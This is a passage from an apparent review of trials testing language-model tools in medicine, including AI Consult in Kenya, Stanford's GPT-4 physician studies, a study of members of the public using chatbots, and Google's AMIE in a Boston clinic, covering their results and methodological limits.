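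In a sample of 2,000 visits, the panel gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI Consult group's notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre that took part, describes this as better decision-making. Their decisions may have improved, but clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing.

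Measures that depend less on the wording of the notes did not improve. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI Consult group received correct antibiotic treatment (which could mean no antibiotics), compared with 46% in the control group. The tool also made no clear difference to the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or to the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. These are the kinds of outcomes a guideline should improve, but some of the groups were small.

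Clinicians often did not follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the difference in results. The trial probably better reflects what happens when a clinic simply turns on such a tool.

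The panel judged 4.2% of the warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so it matters how often clinicians accept bad advice. The overall rates of following the warnings do not show this.

Both Kenyan studies compared the complete tool with no tool. To measure the effect of the guideline summary, Penda would need a third group of clinicians using AI Consult with the same prompt but without the summary. The summary's effect might be small at Penda, where an earlier system of decision trees, together with other quality improvements, had already raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, according to Korom and colleagues.

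### Physicians with GPT-4 or OpenEvidence

Two Stanford-led trials compared physicians who could use GPT-4 and conventional resources with physicians who could use only conventional resources. Both trials used ordinary GPT-4, with no guideline collection attached.

The first trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 did only marginally better than those without it, and both groups did worse than GPT-4 alone.

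The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested how well physicians decide what to do next for a patient, such as which tests to order or how to treat. Each of the 92 physicians received five cases, based on real patients, in which new information appeared step by step. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% on the scoring rubric, and those without it averaged 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). This time, the physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored 43.7%.

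The scoring may have exaggerated the benefit, because the rubric did not deduct points for bad suggestions, which favours longer answers. After adjustment for length, the difference fell to 3.7 points but remained significant. Graders judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could cause severe harm. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, a delay that would matter in a busy clinic.

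GPT-4 clearly improved decisions about diagnosis and management, but the gain on factual questions could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that physicians benefit from more than help looking up facts. If so, a system that only finds the right guideline passage might help them less than one that also discusses the case. The evidence is weak because the trial had relatively few factual questions and the physicians without GPT-4 could already look up facts in UpToDate or on Google.

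A trial at Montefiore Medical Center in New York compares physicians' use of OpenEvidence, a retrieval product, with their use of GPT-4, a general model. Its registry entry, *Comparing OpenEvidence and GPT-4 for Diagnostic Reasoning and Management Decisions*, lists 41 participants and a start date of July 2025. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, *Physician Response Evaluation with Contextual Insights vs Standard Engines*, physicians solve cases based on real patients in a 90-minute video session, and blinded scorers mark their answers.

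This trial measures physicians' decisions, which the product comparisons in Nature Medicine and by Feng and colleagues did not, but it includes only 41 physicians. The GPT-4 trial, with 92, measured the difference to within about 4 points either way. With a similar design, the margin in this smaller trial would be nearly 6 points, so it could easily miss a benefit as large as the one from GPT-4. Like the product comparisons, it also cannot isolate the effect of retrieval.

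The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomised study of 101 US physicians, in which one group could use any tool. OpenEvidence's press release about that group's choices is evidence of what physicians like to use, but it doesn't show whether the tools they chose improved their decisions.

### Members of the public

Patients have more trouble than doctors judging which facts matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in written scenarios, such as having a sudden, severe headache during a night out. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their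 own knowledge.

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer, when it received the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Participants without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

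The first drop in the table, of about 26 points on average, occurred because the models often lacked information they needed. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

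The second drop was larger, at 34 points or more. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant. Participants then had to choose among them, and their final lists were hardly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions relevant. They seem to have had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

A guideline might have helped with the second problem by reducing the number of wrong suggestions, but it could not have supplied a symptom that the participant never mentioned. None of the three models was restricted to clinical guidelines, but not all were ungrounded, because Bean and colleagues chose them partly to include internet search. The study did not test what that search contributed.

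Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with ones simulated by a language model. The simulated participants got better results than the real ones, and their scores only weakly predicted how real people would do. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting this. This is a reason for caution about results from simulated patients, including the automated experiments on AMIE's guidelines.

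The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better and take more care over the answer. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask more of the questions a doctor would. The size of the gap may therefore differ for patients using newer models, but the study gives a strong reason to measure it with real users before offering a chatbot to patients.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

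AMIE asks the patient questions, so it depends less on what patients think to mention. After the simulated consultations, Google and a Boston hospital tried it with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with an urgent but non-emergency problem chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment. The analysis covers the 98 who then saw their clinician. AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the conversation to the clinician. This version ran on Gemini 2.5. Brodeur and colleagues describe no guideline search, so the study is evidence about AMIE's questions and diagnoses, not about guideline grounding.

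A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The physician added something three times, for example to explain when to seek emergency care. No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true share of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone who needed emergency care, so it did not test some of the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

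AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its first suggestion was correct for 56%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list, and some may have adopted its suggestion. This probably explains only a small part of the result, because AMIE was also highly accurate in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

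Blinded physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical records and use AMIE's conversation. The blinding was imperfect. The raters guessed who had written a plan in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct.

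Clinicians who had read the conversation found it helpful for 75% of visits, and in 57% they thought it might have changed what they did. Patients were also mostly positive, although they rated AMIE's empathy lower than the physicians who read the transcripts did. But every patient in the study used AMIE, so there is no comparison with ordinary appointments to show whether it led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or healthier patients.
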